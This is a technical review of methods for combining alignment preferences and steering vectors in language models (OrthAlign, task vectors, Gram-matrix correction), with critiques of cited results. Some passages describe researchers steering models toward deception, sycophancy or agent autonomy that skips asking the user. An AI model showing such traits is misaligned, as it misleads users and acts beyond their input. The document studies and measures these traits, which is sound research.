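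Training a linearised model took about 3.5 hours per preference on one GPU, compared with 2.5 for ordinary DPO, and every use of the model needs an extra derivative calculation. According to *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), linearised image models lose less of their performance than ordinarily fine-tuned ones when task vectors are added, but they still perform worse in absolute terms because ordinary fine-tuning gives better results on each single task.

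### Confining each preference to a subspace

OrthAlign keeps the real, nonlinear network and restricts where each new preference can change it. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OrthAlign*, train for one preference after another, usually harmlessness first. They then apply singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how far the input extends along vᵢ, multiplies the result by σᵢ and adds that much of uᵢ to the output. The parts with large σ matter most to the harmlessness training, and those with small σ hardly affect it. OrthAlign collects output directions uᵢ from the small parts in a matrix Û and projects the helpfulness gradient onto them:

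ΔW_new = ÛÛᵀ∇L_helpful

To choose how many directions to release, the algorithm raises their σ values to the average of the large ones and checks how much this weakens the harmlessness training. It releases as many as it can while keeping at least a set fraction of the original reward on harmlessness data (two thirds by default).

**The guarantee.** Lin and colleagues approximate a safety score g near the current weights by a quadratic function with curvature matrix H. They assume that the gradient of g lies among the k directions of greatest curvature. An update orthogonal to those directions then has no first-order effect on safety, and

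g(θ + Δθ) − g(θ) ≤ ½λ‖Δθ‖²

where λ is the largest curvature outside the k directions. However, this limits how much safety can rise, because a higher g means a safer model. The theorem also assumes that H has no negative eigenvalues, which already rules out any fall in safety from an orthogonal update. The argument would make sense if g were a loss. Even then, the protected directions in the proof come from the curvature of the safety score, while the algorithm takes its directions from the weight matrix, and nothing ensures that they match.

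A second theorem shows that when orthogonal updates are added together, the squared length of the total equals the sum of their squared lengths. This is Pythagoras' theorem, and it describes the size of the weight change, not the model's behaviour.

*Unraveling LoRA Interference* (2025) derives a more direct condition for preserving a model's behavior on an earlier task: the new update should give zero when applied to the inputs that the layer receives on that task. Its method makes this product small rather than exactly zero. OrthAlign's projection restricts the update's output directions but not which inputs trigger it, so helpfulness training can still change a layer's output on a dangerous request, and later layers respond to that change.

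Lin and colleagues trained Llama-3 and Mistral-7B models for harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness in turn. They measured harmlessness as the share of responses to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, that Llama Guard classified as harmless. The table shows this share before and after truthfulness training.

| Model and helpfulness data | DPO: before | DPO: after | OrthAlign: before | OrthAlign: after |
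|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, UltraFeedback | 66.5% | 52.7% | 88.1% | 87.3% |
| Llama-3, HelpSteer2 | 71.2% | 51.9% | 93.8% | 91.3% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 51.0% | 27.1% | 80.6% | 78.0% |
| Mistral-7B, HelpSteer2 | 45.1% | 39.2% | 90.3% | 88.1% |

Harmlessness falls by 6 to 24 points with ordinary DPO but by less than 3 with OrthAlign. This is strong evidence that the restriction protects earlier training in practice. Harmlessness still falls in all four cases, though, while helpfulness rises by 1.6 to 4.0 points. AdvBench can't be used to detect excessive refusals, because every request in it should be refused.

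OrthAlign's average score across the three preferences was 3.0 to 5.8 points higher than that of the best competing method. The paper's headline figure of 13.96% is larger, apparently because it refers to the sum of the three scores.

Reversing the training order is a harder test of whether OrthAlign's updates interfere with each other. On Llama-3 with UltraFeedback, training for harmlessness first gave 88.1% harmlessness and a 71.1% win rate for helpfulness. Training for helpfulness first gave 92.7% and 61.9%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to the order because the averages are similar (79.6% and 77.3%). But ordinary DPO for helpfulness alone reaches 77.2%, so the later harmlessness training seems to have lowered helpfulness, which OrthAlign was supposed to protect, by about 15 points. Such a large effect of order suggests that the updates do interfere.

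The number of released directions also affects the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness. In tests that fixed this number, harmlessness fell from 93.8% with 12 directions to 81.3% with 26, while helpfulness hardly changed with 14 or more.

### Why orthogonal changes still interact

The two-layer example shows that two weight changes can interact even when their dot product is zero. The changes, (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), are orthogonal, but applying both gives 2.25x instead of the 2x that would result if their effects simply added. Any two updates to different layers are orthogonal because they change different weights.

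Nonlinear layers can make the result much worse. *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* (2024) gives an example with the function w₂ · ReLU(w₁x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Starting from zero weights, one model learns (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and gives a positive output only for positive x. The other learns (−1, 1) and gives a positive output only for negative x. The task vectors are orthogonal, but their sum is (0, 2), which outputs zero for every x. If the vectors are added at unequal strengths, the merged model gives a positive output only for the same inputs as the model with the stronger vector. No model could satisfy both aims, so a better merging method wouldn't help, but the conflict can't be detected from the zero dot product.

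In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested strict orthogonality in an image generator. They trained a LoRA module for each of 30 concepts and merged them in pairs. For each pair, random masks assigned every output coordinate to at most one module, which made the modules' outputs exactly orthogonal. As a control, they used independent masks that could overlap. Participants judged which picture represented both concepts better. They preferred the orthogonal version to the control in 52.7% of cases, so orthogonality itself made little difference to how well the concepts combined. They preferred plain addition to the orthogonal version in 81.3% of cases, probably because masking lowered the image quality.

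Other studies found that orthogonality helps. In *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025), merged models became more accurate as the researchers made the LoRA modules more orthogonal. In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation that fits both sets of results. If a model uses separate internal features for separate tasks, its task vectors don't interfere and its weights also show an orthogonal structure, so orthogonality would be a sign of separation rather than its cause. They still found that penalizing non-orthogonal updates during training improved merging.

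They also prove that in a linearised model, two tasks avoid interfering if and only if each task's update leaves the model's outputs on the other task's inputs unchanged. Helpfulness and verbosity apply to the same prompts, so a verbosity vector could meet this condition only by changing nothing. Users need a vector that changes length while keeping helpfulness constant, and the angle between weight vectors doesn't measure whether a vector does this.

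Some conflicts between preferences may come from the training prompts rather than the weights. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 64 responses to each prompt and found that on pure safety prompts over 30% of responses got the lowest helpfulness score, however many they sampled. They replaced these prompts with 5,856 new ones that combine a safety issue with a request the model can help with. Training on the new data beat OrthAlign by an average of 11.0 points on harmlessness and 7.6 on helpfulness. The better prompts evidently removed conflict that OrthAlign's projection had left, though this doesn't show that the projection is useless, because the training data differed.

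### Adding another preference

The three methods differ in what a developer must train when users ask for one more preference.

| Method | New training | Effect on earlier preferences | Further work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection after training | One model, plus two opposed models the first time | Vectors stay unchanged | Search for new strengths on labelled examples |
| TS-DPO | One linearised update | Updates stay unchanged | Extra computation whenever the model runs |
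| OrthAlign | One run from the latest model | Training protects them, incompletely | Choose a subspace using data for earlier preferences |

Reversing a single preference by projection requires three fine-tuned models, whereas swapping the labels and training the opposite model directly requires one. Projection saves training only if many reversals share the same instruction component. The preference vectors of Liang and colleagues require two training runs for each new preference, but no separate estimate of that component.

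OrthAlign suits a fixed list of preferences better than a changing one. Each run starts from the model that the previous runs produced, so revising the first preference means repeating every later run. Lin and colleagues evaluated their finished models at only one setting, so their results don't show whether a user could strengthen or weaken one preference afterwards. TS-DPO makes it easy to revise a preference or adjust its strength, but its only test so far covers two preferences on a model with a billion parameters.

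## What goes wrong when activation vectors are added together, and how it is measured

The simplest way to combine preferences with steering vectors is again to take a weighted sum, but this works much worse than steering with one vector. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) steered Qwen-2.5-7B towards personality traits such as empathy, humour and deception, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the responses from 0 to 10 for the requested traits. Single vectors raised the average score from 1.29 to 2.89, but pairs of vectors only raised it from 1.66 to 1.69.

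### Length, angle and total push

A steering vector's length depends on how far apart the contrasting activations lie, which differs between traits. At layer 7 of Llama-3.2-3B, Ghasemi and colleagues found that the longest trait vector was 2.8 times as long as the shortest. The ratio was 1.4 at layer 14 and 1.6 at layer 21, and the trait with the longest vector changed with depth. If a user adds two orthogonal vectors of lengths 2.8 and 1 at equal strengths, the sum has a cosine of 0.94 with the longer vector and 0.34 with the shorter one, so the longer vector's trait dominates.

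Rescaling every vector to length 1 removes this imbalance but doesn't change the angles. Among vectors for five conversational tones at layer 14, the cosine was −0.45 between concise and expert and 0.46 between casual and empathetic. Adding the concise and expert vectors, each at strength 1, therefore moves the activation by only 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 along each vector, because the two partly cancel. Adding the casual and empathetic vectors at the same strengths moves it by 1.46 along each, more than two and a half times as far.

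The concise and expert vectors may conflict partly because of the prompts used to create them. The expert prompt called for advanced terminology and citations of research, which make an answer longer. Moving to another layer doesn't reliably help, since the vectors for the same two tones can be nearly orthogonal at one layer and strongly opposed at another.

Adding vectors together can push the activation too far, even when the vectors are orthogonal. The sum of n orthogonal vectors of equal length is √n times as long as one of them, so four preferences at full strength push the activation twice as far as one does. The next table shows what happened when Ghasemi and colleagues increased the strength of pairs of trait vectors in Qwen-2.5-7B. Coherence is a score from 0 to 100 for whether the text makes sense.

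| Strength multiplier | Trait score | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.13 | 92.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.16 | 90.1 |
| 1 | 2.02 | 45.8 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.0 |

The text became incoherent before the traits had noticeably increased, so no steering strength was useful. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) gives an example in which one strong push along several traits cut coherence by 90 points and the trait score by almost 10. The model mostly repeated the words "just", "it" and "right".

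### Tests of plain addition

Researchers have known since 2024 that simply adding activation vectors together tends to fail. Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, computed vectors for five behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat: myopia (preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later), wealth seeking, sycophancy, agreeableness and opposition to immigration. They asked the model questions with two possible answers and measured how often it chose the one that matched each behaviour.

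They merged the five vectors into one by summing or averaging them, with or without their individually tuned strengths, and then added or subtracted the result, for eight variants in total. Only myopia kept a substantial effect in the intended direction. For immigration, adding the merged vector generally made the matching answer less common, and subtracting it made that answer more common.

Injecting each vector at a different layer, from 11 to 15, worked better. Myopia and wealth seeking responded about as strongly as they had to single vectors, while agreeableness and opposition to immigration responded weakly and unreliably. Sycophancy didn't respond, but it had hardly responded to its own vector either. At moderate strengths, the model's accuracy at predicting the next token fell by only a couple of percentage points.

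Vectors injected at separate layers still combine, because each layer adds its output to a running total. A vector injected at layer 11 is still part of the activation at layer 15, where the last vector is added. The comparison also favoured separate layers, because van der Weij and colleagues tried 81 overall strengths for them but only fixed strengths for the merged vectors. Some of the improvement may therefore come from finding a better total strength.

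In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue that plain addition can work if each vector has its own best layer and the vectors are nearly orthogonal. In four models, they added a vector for the response language at an early layer and one for conciseness nearer the middle. The results varied widely between languages and were generally worse than asking the model for a brief answer in that language.

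Kang and colleagues suggest that the two vectors overlap slightly at later layers. Their measure of conciseness may also contribute. It compares a response's token count with that of an unsteered response, so a response can seem less concise just because it is in one of the many languages that need more tokens than English for the same content.

For a wider view of which pairs combine, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested all 171 pairs of 19 traits in Qwen3-8B. They classify the outcomes by each trait's score out of 100 and how far it falls below its score with a single vector:

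- **Constructive:** both traits score at least 50, and neither has lost more than 20 points.
- **Dominant:** one trait scores at least 50, while the other has lost more than 20 points.
- **Destructive:** both traits have lost more than 20 points.

They also distinguish natural traits, which the model already shows strongly without steering, from steerable ones, which it shows only when steered.

| Pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
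|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| Total | 64 | 67 | 40 |

All 40 destructive pairs consist of two steerable traits. One explanation is that the model shows natural traits even without their vectors, so cancelling one of those vectors has little effect. This is simpler than the account of Zeng and colleagues, who describe natural traits as anchors. They also gave both vectors the maximum strength, which usually pushes the model further than one vector would. Some of the destructive results may therefore come from the size of the push rather than a conflict between the traits. Replacing one of the two vectors with a random vector of the same length could help tell these two causes apart, but they tested no random vectors.

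### Four ways to combine writing preferences

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) compared several ways of combining vectors. They tested 36 writing preferences, such as a formal tone, rhetorical questions or the style of a children's book, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. For each preference, a Claude model wrote instructions to follow it and instructions to avoid it. The model under test then answered general questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, under both kinds of instruction. The preference's vector was the difference between the model's average activations under the two kinds.

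The layer (16 or 20) and strength for each vector were chosen to express the preference as strongly as possible while keeping coherence at 75 or above. Some vectors worked poorly even when used alone. Bullet points, step-by-step structure and a formal tone were among the easiest preferences to steer in both models, while rhymes, screenplays and tweets were among the hardest. Rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines, but steering adds the same vector at every token.

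They then combined two vectors in four ways:

- **Orthogonalised:** remove from the second vector its component along the first, then add both at their tuned strengths.
- **Different layers:** add each vector at its own tuned layer, moving the second down by one layer if both have the same one.
- **Tuned mean:** multiply each vector by its tuned strength and add the average.
- **Unit norm:** rescale both vectors to length 1, average them and multiply by one shared strength.

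The table shows results on the kind of questions used to produce the vectors. Scores are out of 100, and the change is relative to the scores with single vectors. Standard errors are about 3 to 5 points for the average and 1 to 4 points for coherence.

| Model and method | First trait | Second trait | Average | Change | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: orthogonalised | 45.2 | 48.3 | 46.8 | −28.5 | 36.8 |
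| Qwen: different layers | 51.3 | 48.5 | 49.9 | −26.6 | 40.5 |
| Qwen: tuned mean | 43.2 | 47.6 | 45.4 | −29.9 | 47.9 |
| Qwen: unit norm, layer 16 | 39.4 | 33.5 | 36.5 | −40.1 | 97.0 |
| Qwen: unit norm, layer 20 | 63.0 | 49.7 | 56.4 | −20.1 | 75.9 |
| Llama: orthogonalised | 63.9 | 49.0 | 56.5 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Llama: different layers | 55.2 | 50.7 | 53.0 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Llama: tuned mean | 61.9 | 42.8 | 52.3 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
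| Llama: unit norm, layer 16 | 51.0 | 41.4 | 46.2 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Llama: unit norm, layer 20 | 55.8 | 42.6 | 49.2 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method lost at least 15 points of trait expression, and only the unit-norm methods kept the text coherent. On Qwen, unit norm at layer 20 had the highest expression and acceptable coherence. On Llama, orthogonalising gave the highest expression, but coherence was only 56.0. Giving the vectors equal length didn't equalise their effects, since unit norm at layer 20 left a gap of about 13 points between the two traits on both models.

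The unit-norm methods may be more coherent because they change the activations less. Subbiah and colleagues set the shared strength to twice the average length of the steering vectors. For two orthogonal vectors, this makes the combined vector 1.4 times as long as an average steering vector. If these two vectors both have average length, adding them at tuned strengths gives a longer combined vector whenever both strengths exceed 1, and the search allowed strengths up to 5.5.

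The orthogonalised method is also a weak test of orthogonalisation, because it removes the shared component only when both vectors have the same tuned layer. When the layers differ, the orthogonalised, different-layers and tuned-mean methods all add each vector at its own layer, so results for those pairs can't reveal any difference between the methods. The orthogonalised method also keeps the strengths tuned for single vectors, so the total push can still be too large even when the vectors no longer overlap.

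Subbiah and colleagues next applied up to four vectors while the models wrote summaries and emails. The models expressed the preferences less with each one added. With four, most methods scored zero or below on a scale from −2 (the response goes against the preference) to 2. For the unit-norm methods, coherence rose as more vectors were added. Averaging explains both changes. The average of n orthogonal unit vectors has length 1/√n and moves the activation by only 1/n along each vector, so each of four preferences gets a quarter of the push it would get alone. Raising the shared strength would restore the preferences, but also the risk of incoherent text.

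Part of the drop may come from the change of task rather than from combining vectors, because many single vectors also worked less well on summaries and emails than on the original questions. The effects weakened more on summaries, perhaps because summaries are usually impersonal. Second-person narration and headers transferred poorly in both models, while the style of a tweet became stronger. The loss is hard to quantify because GPT-4.1-mini scored the original questions from 0 to 100 and GPT-4o scored the writing tasks from −2 to 2. Still, vector strengths that work on one kind of prompt may need retuning for another.

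### Measuring changes that nobody requested

The tests so far scored the requested preferences but not other preferences that might have changed with them. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) applied one vector at a time to a Qwen agent and measured five traits. The vectors were nearly orthogonal (largest cosine 0.086), but most belong to different layers, so the cosines are hard to interpret. The autonomy vector increased the number of actions by 1.00 standard deviations, slightly more than it increased autonomy (0.94). The deference vector increased the number of actions by 0.75 standard deviations and reduced deference by 0.52.

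Some of these measures are unreliable. Yap counts an agent as autonomous if it never asks the user anything and as deferential if it does, so one score always rises when the other falls, and an agent that does nothing counts as autonomous. The vectors for persistence and risk calibration had the largest effects on autonomy (1.29 standard deviations each), but they mostly stopped the model from asking questions without making it act more. The increases in actions are better evidence of spillover, because an inactive agent can't produce them.

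Pan and colleagues designed a measure for spillover between values. A judge model sees a steered and an unsteered answer to the same question and picks the one that puts more emphasis on a given value. For a target value i among K values, they define

target effect = P(the judge picks the steered answer on value i)

spillover = the average of the same probability over the other K − 1 values

net steering effect = target effect − spillover

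A probability of 50% means no change. Answers are compared with each other because scoring them one at a time was too coarse to detect small shifts in emphasis.

Suppose two vectors, A and B, are both meant to make answers to climate questions emphasise fairness. The table shows how often the judge picks the steered answer.

| Value | Vector A | Vector B |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness (the target) | 80% | 64% |
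| Accuracy | 75% | 50% |
| Economics | 85% | 52% |
| Future generations | 80% | 48% |
| Spillover | 80% | 50% |
| Net steering effect | 0 | 14 points |

Vector A increases fairness more than vector B does, but it increases everything else just as much, perhaps by making the answers more opinionated, so it gives a user no specific control over fairness. Vector B hardly changes anything except fairness. A test of fairness alone would still rank A higher.

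A net steering effect near zero can also mean that nothing has changed. When Pan and colleagues placed vectors at separate layers, as van der Weij and colleagues had suggested, the target effect was 50.6% and the spillover was 49.1%. Those vectors were too weak to have much effect, whereas the problem with vector A is spillover.

The average can also hide large changes. If the three other values scored 90%, 50% and 10%, the spillover would be 50%, the same as if none had changed. The net steering effect also increases when a vector suppresses the other values. A vector with a target effect of 50% and a spillover of 36% has a net steering effect of 14 points, the same as vector B, but it only makes the other values less prominent. Checking whether the other values changed requires measuring how far each one is from 50%.

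### Balance and coherence

When a user requests several preferences at once, an average score can hide the failure of one of them. Ghasemi and colleagues therefore use the geometric gain. Let Δ_k be the change in the score for requested attribute k. The size of the geometric gain is the geometric mean of the absolute changes:

(|Δ₁| × |Δ₂| × … × |Δ_K|)^(1/K)

The formula in the paper also adds a tiny constant to each change for numerical stability. The gain is positive only if every attribute improves, and negative otherwise. For example, changes of +4 and −0.5 have an ordinary average of 1.75 but a geometric gain of −1.41.

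In tests with three tones at a time, plain addition raised the average score on all three models, but the geometric gain was negative.

| Model | Average score before | Average score after | Geometric gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.22 | 5.49 | −0.13 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5.21 | 5.62 | −0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.16 | 5.74 | −0.07 |

The exact values may be unreliable. For a single attribute, the geometric gain should equal the ordinary gain, but for single tones on Llama-3.2-3B the paper reports a geometric gain of 2.52 and a rise in the average score of only 1.95.

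The geometric gain also ranks some failures strangely. Once one attribute has fallen, improving the other lowers the score further. A large improvement in one attribute with a small loss in the other scores −1.41, which is worse than the −1 for a one-point fall in both. When the gain is negative, its sign is therefore more informative than its size.

A simpler measure, the fraction of attributes improved, is the share of requested attributes whose scores rise, averaged over the responses. With plain addition on Llama-3.2-3B, the paper's table gives 93% for one personality trait, 42% for two and 29% for three, though its text gives 32% for two. A tiny improvement counts as much as a large one. Like the geometric gain, this measure covers only the requested attributes, so it doesn't measure spillover.

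Coherence scores are necessary because strong steering can produce text that clearly shows a trait but is unusable. The judge model rates coherence based on grammar, consistency and whether the response answers the question. Ghasemi and colleagues tell their judge to ignore factual correctness, so a fluent but wrong answer can get the top coherence score.

Methods often differ in both coherence and expression, which makes them hard to rank. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) adjusts each method's strength until coherence is about 80, then compares the trait scores. The same adjustment would make the comparison of writing preferences fairer. On Qwen, coherence was 36.8 with the orthogonalised vectors and 75.9 with unit norm at layer 20, so the result depends on the strengths as well as on how the vectors were combined.

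## Orthogonalisation and the inverse Gram matrix

Steering vectors interfere with each other partly because they overlap, so an obvious remedy is to remove the overlap before adding them. The best-known method is Gram-Schmidt orthogonalisation, which goes through the vectors in order and subtracts from each one its components along the vectors before it.

### Removing the overlap one vector at a time

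Take two vectors of length 1, a for economics and b for fairness, with a cosine of 0.7. Gram-Schmidt keeps a and replaces b with

b′ = b − 0.7a

The new vector b′ is orthogonal to the economics direction a and has a length of 0.71. Adding b′ moves the activation towards fairness without moving it along a, but adding a still moves the activation 0.7 along the original fairness direction b. If we started with b instead, adding the adjusted economics vector would not move the activation along b, but adding b would still move it along a.

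With more vectors, Gram-Schmidt removes more from the later ones. When *The Algebra of Narratives and the Monitoring of Their Relative Dominance* (2026) applied it to vectors for twelve policy narratives, the first stayed unchanged and the later ones shrank progressively, until the set no longer represented the narratives. Löwdin's symmetric method, which *Symmetric orthogonalization and probabilistic weights in resource quantification* (2025) compares with Gram-Schmidt, doesn't depend on the order of the vectors. In the example, it rotates a and b away from each other by 22 degrees each. The new vectors are orthogonal, but the new economics vector still has a projection of 0.38 on the original b.

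Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, use an order-independent change of coordinates to set several traits to chosen levels. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reduced the overlap during training. It trained its personality vectors one after another instead of independently, which greatly reduced correlations such as the one between extraversion and openness.

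### Correcting all the strengths at once

Pan and colleagues leave the directions as they are and correct the strengths. Adding K directions of length 1 at strengths α₁ to α_K gives a push

p = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α_K v_K

The projection of p on v_j is the sum of α_k(v_j · v_k) over all k, which is entry j of Gα, where G is the Gram matrix. Plain addition sets α = w, so the push projects onto the directions as Gw, although the user asked for w. The correction is to use

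α = G⁻¹w

The projections are then GG⁻¹w = w, as requested. This works for any profile as long as no direction is a linear combination of the others, and the only extra computation is inverting one small matrix.

Suppose a user wants more economics and no change in fairness, so w = (1, 0). Plain addition gives projections of 1 on a and 0.7 on b, so fairness shifts 70% as much as economics. The corrected strengths are 1/(1 − 0.7²) = 1.96 for a and −0.7 × 1.96 = −1.37 for b. These give projections of 1.96 − 0.7 × 1.37 = 1 on a and 0.7 × 1.96 − 1.37 = 0 on b.

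The vector 1.96a − 1.37b is called the dual vector of a. Every direction has a dual vector, whose dot product is 1 with its own direction and 0 with all the others. Gram-Schmidt would produce the same vector, apart from its length, if that direction came last, so the correction treats every preference as if it came last. The corrected push for a whole profile is the sum of the dual vectors weighted by w.

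Pan and colleagues also derive the correction from an objective that rewards the requested emphases and penalises long pushes. The resulting strengths are proportional to G⁻¹Mᵀw, where M is the matrix of how much each strength changes the emphasis on each value in the text. This reduces to G⁻¹w only if M is the identity matrix, which means each strength already affects only its own value. If emphasis follows the projections, as the leakage argument assumes, then M = G and the formula gives plain addition. A better justification for the correction is that it gives the shortest push whose projections onto the value directions equal the requested emphases. Pan and colleagues tried to measure M, but its entries were tiny and varied so much between questions that the resulting strengths were unusable.

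### Why similar directions need a long push

The two corrected pushes mostly cancel, but their sum is still longer than plain steering along a. When the cosine between the two directions is 0.7, it is 1.40 times as long. At 0.95, the strengths are 10.3 and −9.7, and the combined push is 3.2 times as long. Its cosine with a is only 0.31, so it is mostly perpendicular to the direction the researchers extracted. Long pushes can make text incoherent, and the large strengths also multiply small errors in the estimated directions.

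The condition number of G summarises this risk. For two directions with cosine c, any request splits into a part that moves both preferences together and a part that moves them in opposite directions. Plain addition multiplies the first part by 1 + c and the second by 1 − c, and the correction divides each part by the same factor. The ratio of these factors is the condition number, which is 1 for orthogonal directions, 5.7 at a cosine of 0.7 and 39 at 0.95. With more directions, it is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of G. The condition number describes the worst case, so even at a cosine of 0.95, a request for equal amounts of both preferences doesn't need large strengths.

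The regularised version adds a constant β to the diagonal before inverting:

α = (G + βI)⁻¹w

The two divisors become 1 + c + β and 1 − c + β, so the second can no longer get close to zero. At a cosine of 0.7 and β = 0.5, requesting economics alone gives projections of 0.57 on a and 0.20 on b. The unintended movement along b is 35% of the intended movement along a, half of what it is with plain addition. For the same movement along a, the push is 1.12 times as long as with plain steering, compared with 1.40 times when β = 0. As β grows, the method approaches plain addition with a smaller overall strength.

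Pan and colleagues tried several values of β on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 20 questions. At an overall strength of 20, the exact inverse, without regularisation, worked best, and they conclude that any departure from it makes the results worse. But at a strength of 30, the exact inverse scored −7.9% and β = 0.5 scored +7.5%. Regularisation shortens the push, so it may need a higher overall strength, and 20 questions are too few to tell.

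### Steering answers about climate

The main experiment used questions about climate from the website StackExchange. A language model labelled 1,255 of them for twelve values, which Pan and colleagues grouped into four: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and future generations. They then extracted directions in four ways:

- **Contrast:** the average difference in activations between persona and neutral prompts, over all the questions.
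- **Single pair:** the same difference for one pair of prompts.
- **Principal component:** the main axis of variation among the differences.
- **Probe:** the weights of a classifier that detects whether a question involves the value.

They steered Llama-3.2-3B towards one value at a time on 200 questions, with a DeepSeek model as the judge. As before, a target effect or spillover of 50% means no change.

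| Directions | Condition number | Corrected | Target effect | Spillover | Net steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 24.4 | No | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9% |
| Contrast | 24.4 | Yes | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0% |
| Principal component | 7.8 | No | 53.3% | 49.6% | 3.7% |
| Principal component | 7.8 | Yes | 57.5% | 49.5% | 7.8% |
| Single pair | 14.2 | No | 52.1% | 48.2% | 3.2% |
| Single pair | 14.2 | Yes | 53.4% | 46.9% | 6.4% |
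| Probe | 1.9 | No | 55.5% | 49.7% | 5.8% |

In one example, someone asks how to get a landlord to install better insulation, and the model is steered towards accuracy. The uncorrected answer argues from cost savings and property value. The corrected one suggests checking the attic and walls, taking photos as evidence and measuring the insulation's R-value.

About 80% of the gain for contrast directions comes from spillover falling to 42.9%. The correction made the other values less prominent, although it was meant to leave them unchanged, which would give a spillover of 50%. When the target was technology and economics, the target effect was only 53.0%, while spillover fell to 39.6%. When the target was future generations, the target effect was 48.8%, so emphasis on the target did not increase. Principal components come closer to the aim, since the target effect rises and spillover stays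 near 50%. But they failed on social justice, where spillover (54.9%) exceeded the target effect (49.5%).

The uncorrected contrast directions had hardly any spillover to remove. Their cosines range from 0.54 to 0.87, so steering towards one value would be expected to raise the others considerably, but spillover averaged 49.4%. *PERSONA* (2026) also found that similarity between vectors overstated their effect on each other's traits in the text. Its vectors for nervousness and carelessness correlated at 0.60, but steering towards nervousness changed carelessness only 18% as much as it changed nervousness. Zeng and colleagues conclude from their tests of trait pairs that cosines help predict how two traits will interact but are not enough on their own.

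The probe results don't fit Pan and colleagues' description of probe directions as "causally inert", meaning that they detect a value but can't change it. On the 3B model, the probes' target effect was 55.5%, about the same as the 55.2% for uncorrected contrast directions. When GPT-4o judged the methods on 50 questions, uncorrected probes had a net effect of 8.1%, more than any other uncorrected method. The description fits the 8B model better, where their net effect was 0.1%.

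Pan and colleagues set the push to about 15% of the activation's length, but they don't make clear whether that is before or after the correction. If they used the same multiplier for both, their cosines imply that the corrected pushes were 1.3 to 2.2 times as long as the uncorrected ones, depending on the value, which could explain part of the gain. In a smaller test with 20 questions, uncorrected steering at a strength of 45 had a net effect of 11.7%, about the same as corrected steering at 26 (10.4%). This result also contradicts the paper's claim that more strength can't help uncorrected steering.

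At equal multipliers, correction did better than no correction at all five strengths tested. But the small test's results are hard to reconcile with the main test's. At a strength of 26, corrected spillover was 63.3% on the 20 questions and 42.9% on the 200, a large difference to attribute to chance. A comparison on the full set of questions, with pushes of equal length, would show how much the corrected direction itself contributes.

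### Other models, more values and medical ethics

Pan and colleagues repeated the test with contrast directions on other models, with more values and on questions about medical ethics.

| Test | Questions | Condition number | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, 4 values, Llama-3.2-3B | 200 | 24.4 | 5.9% | 14.0% |
| Climate, 4 values, Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 16.4 | 1.0% | 3.4% |
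| Climate, 4 values, Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 11.8 | 2.5% | 7.2% |
| Climate, 8 values, Llama-3.2-3B | 50 | 157.6 | −3.5% | 9.0% |
| Climate, 10 values, Llama-3.2-3B | 50 | 208.7 | −3.4% | 6.7% |
| Climate, 12 values, Llama-3.2-3B | 50 | 329.7 | 6.0% | 17.8% |
| Medical ethics, 4 values | 50 | 5.3 | 2.5% | 14.2% |

The correction improves the net effect in every row, but on the 8B model hardly anything changes with or without it. The paper's appendix gives 1.2% and 4.0% for that comparison, and 3.3% for corrected single-pair directions, where the main text gives 6.0%. Differences of this size between methods on the 8B model therefore mean little.

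The Qwen model is a better test of whether the correction removes spillover, because it had some spillover before the correction. Spillover was 57.1% before the correction and 57.8% after it, so the whole gain came from the target effect, which rose from 59.6% to 65.0%.

Even in the tests with up to twelve values, the researchers steered the model towards only one at a time. Without the correction, this adds a single vector, however many other values they measure. Pan and colleagues nevertheless attribute the poor uncorrected results to directions that interfere when the model is steered along more of them at once. The number of values affects how finely the researchers divide them and how many directions the correction has to avoid. With eight values, the correction changed the net effect of steering towards accuracy from −33.4% to −3.7%, so accuracy still rose no more than the other values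 did. Emphasis on fairness to people living today improved from 6.0% to 36.0%, while precaution and resilience hardly changed.

In medical ethics, the values were autonomy, duties of care, fair distribution and evidence. Evidence rose from −2.7% to 32.6%, which accounted for three quarters of the average gain. Duties of care got worse, from 10.3% to 5.7%. Evidence may be easier to separate from the other values because it concerns facts rather than moral principles.

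The correction also works better when the value is already relevant. On climate questions labelled as connected with the target value, the corrected net effect was 21.5%, compared with 8.2% on the others. Steering seems to amplify considerations the model would already raise more than it introduces new ones.

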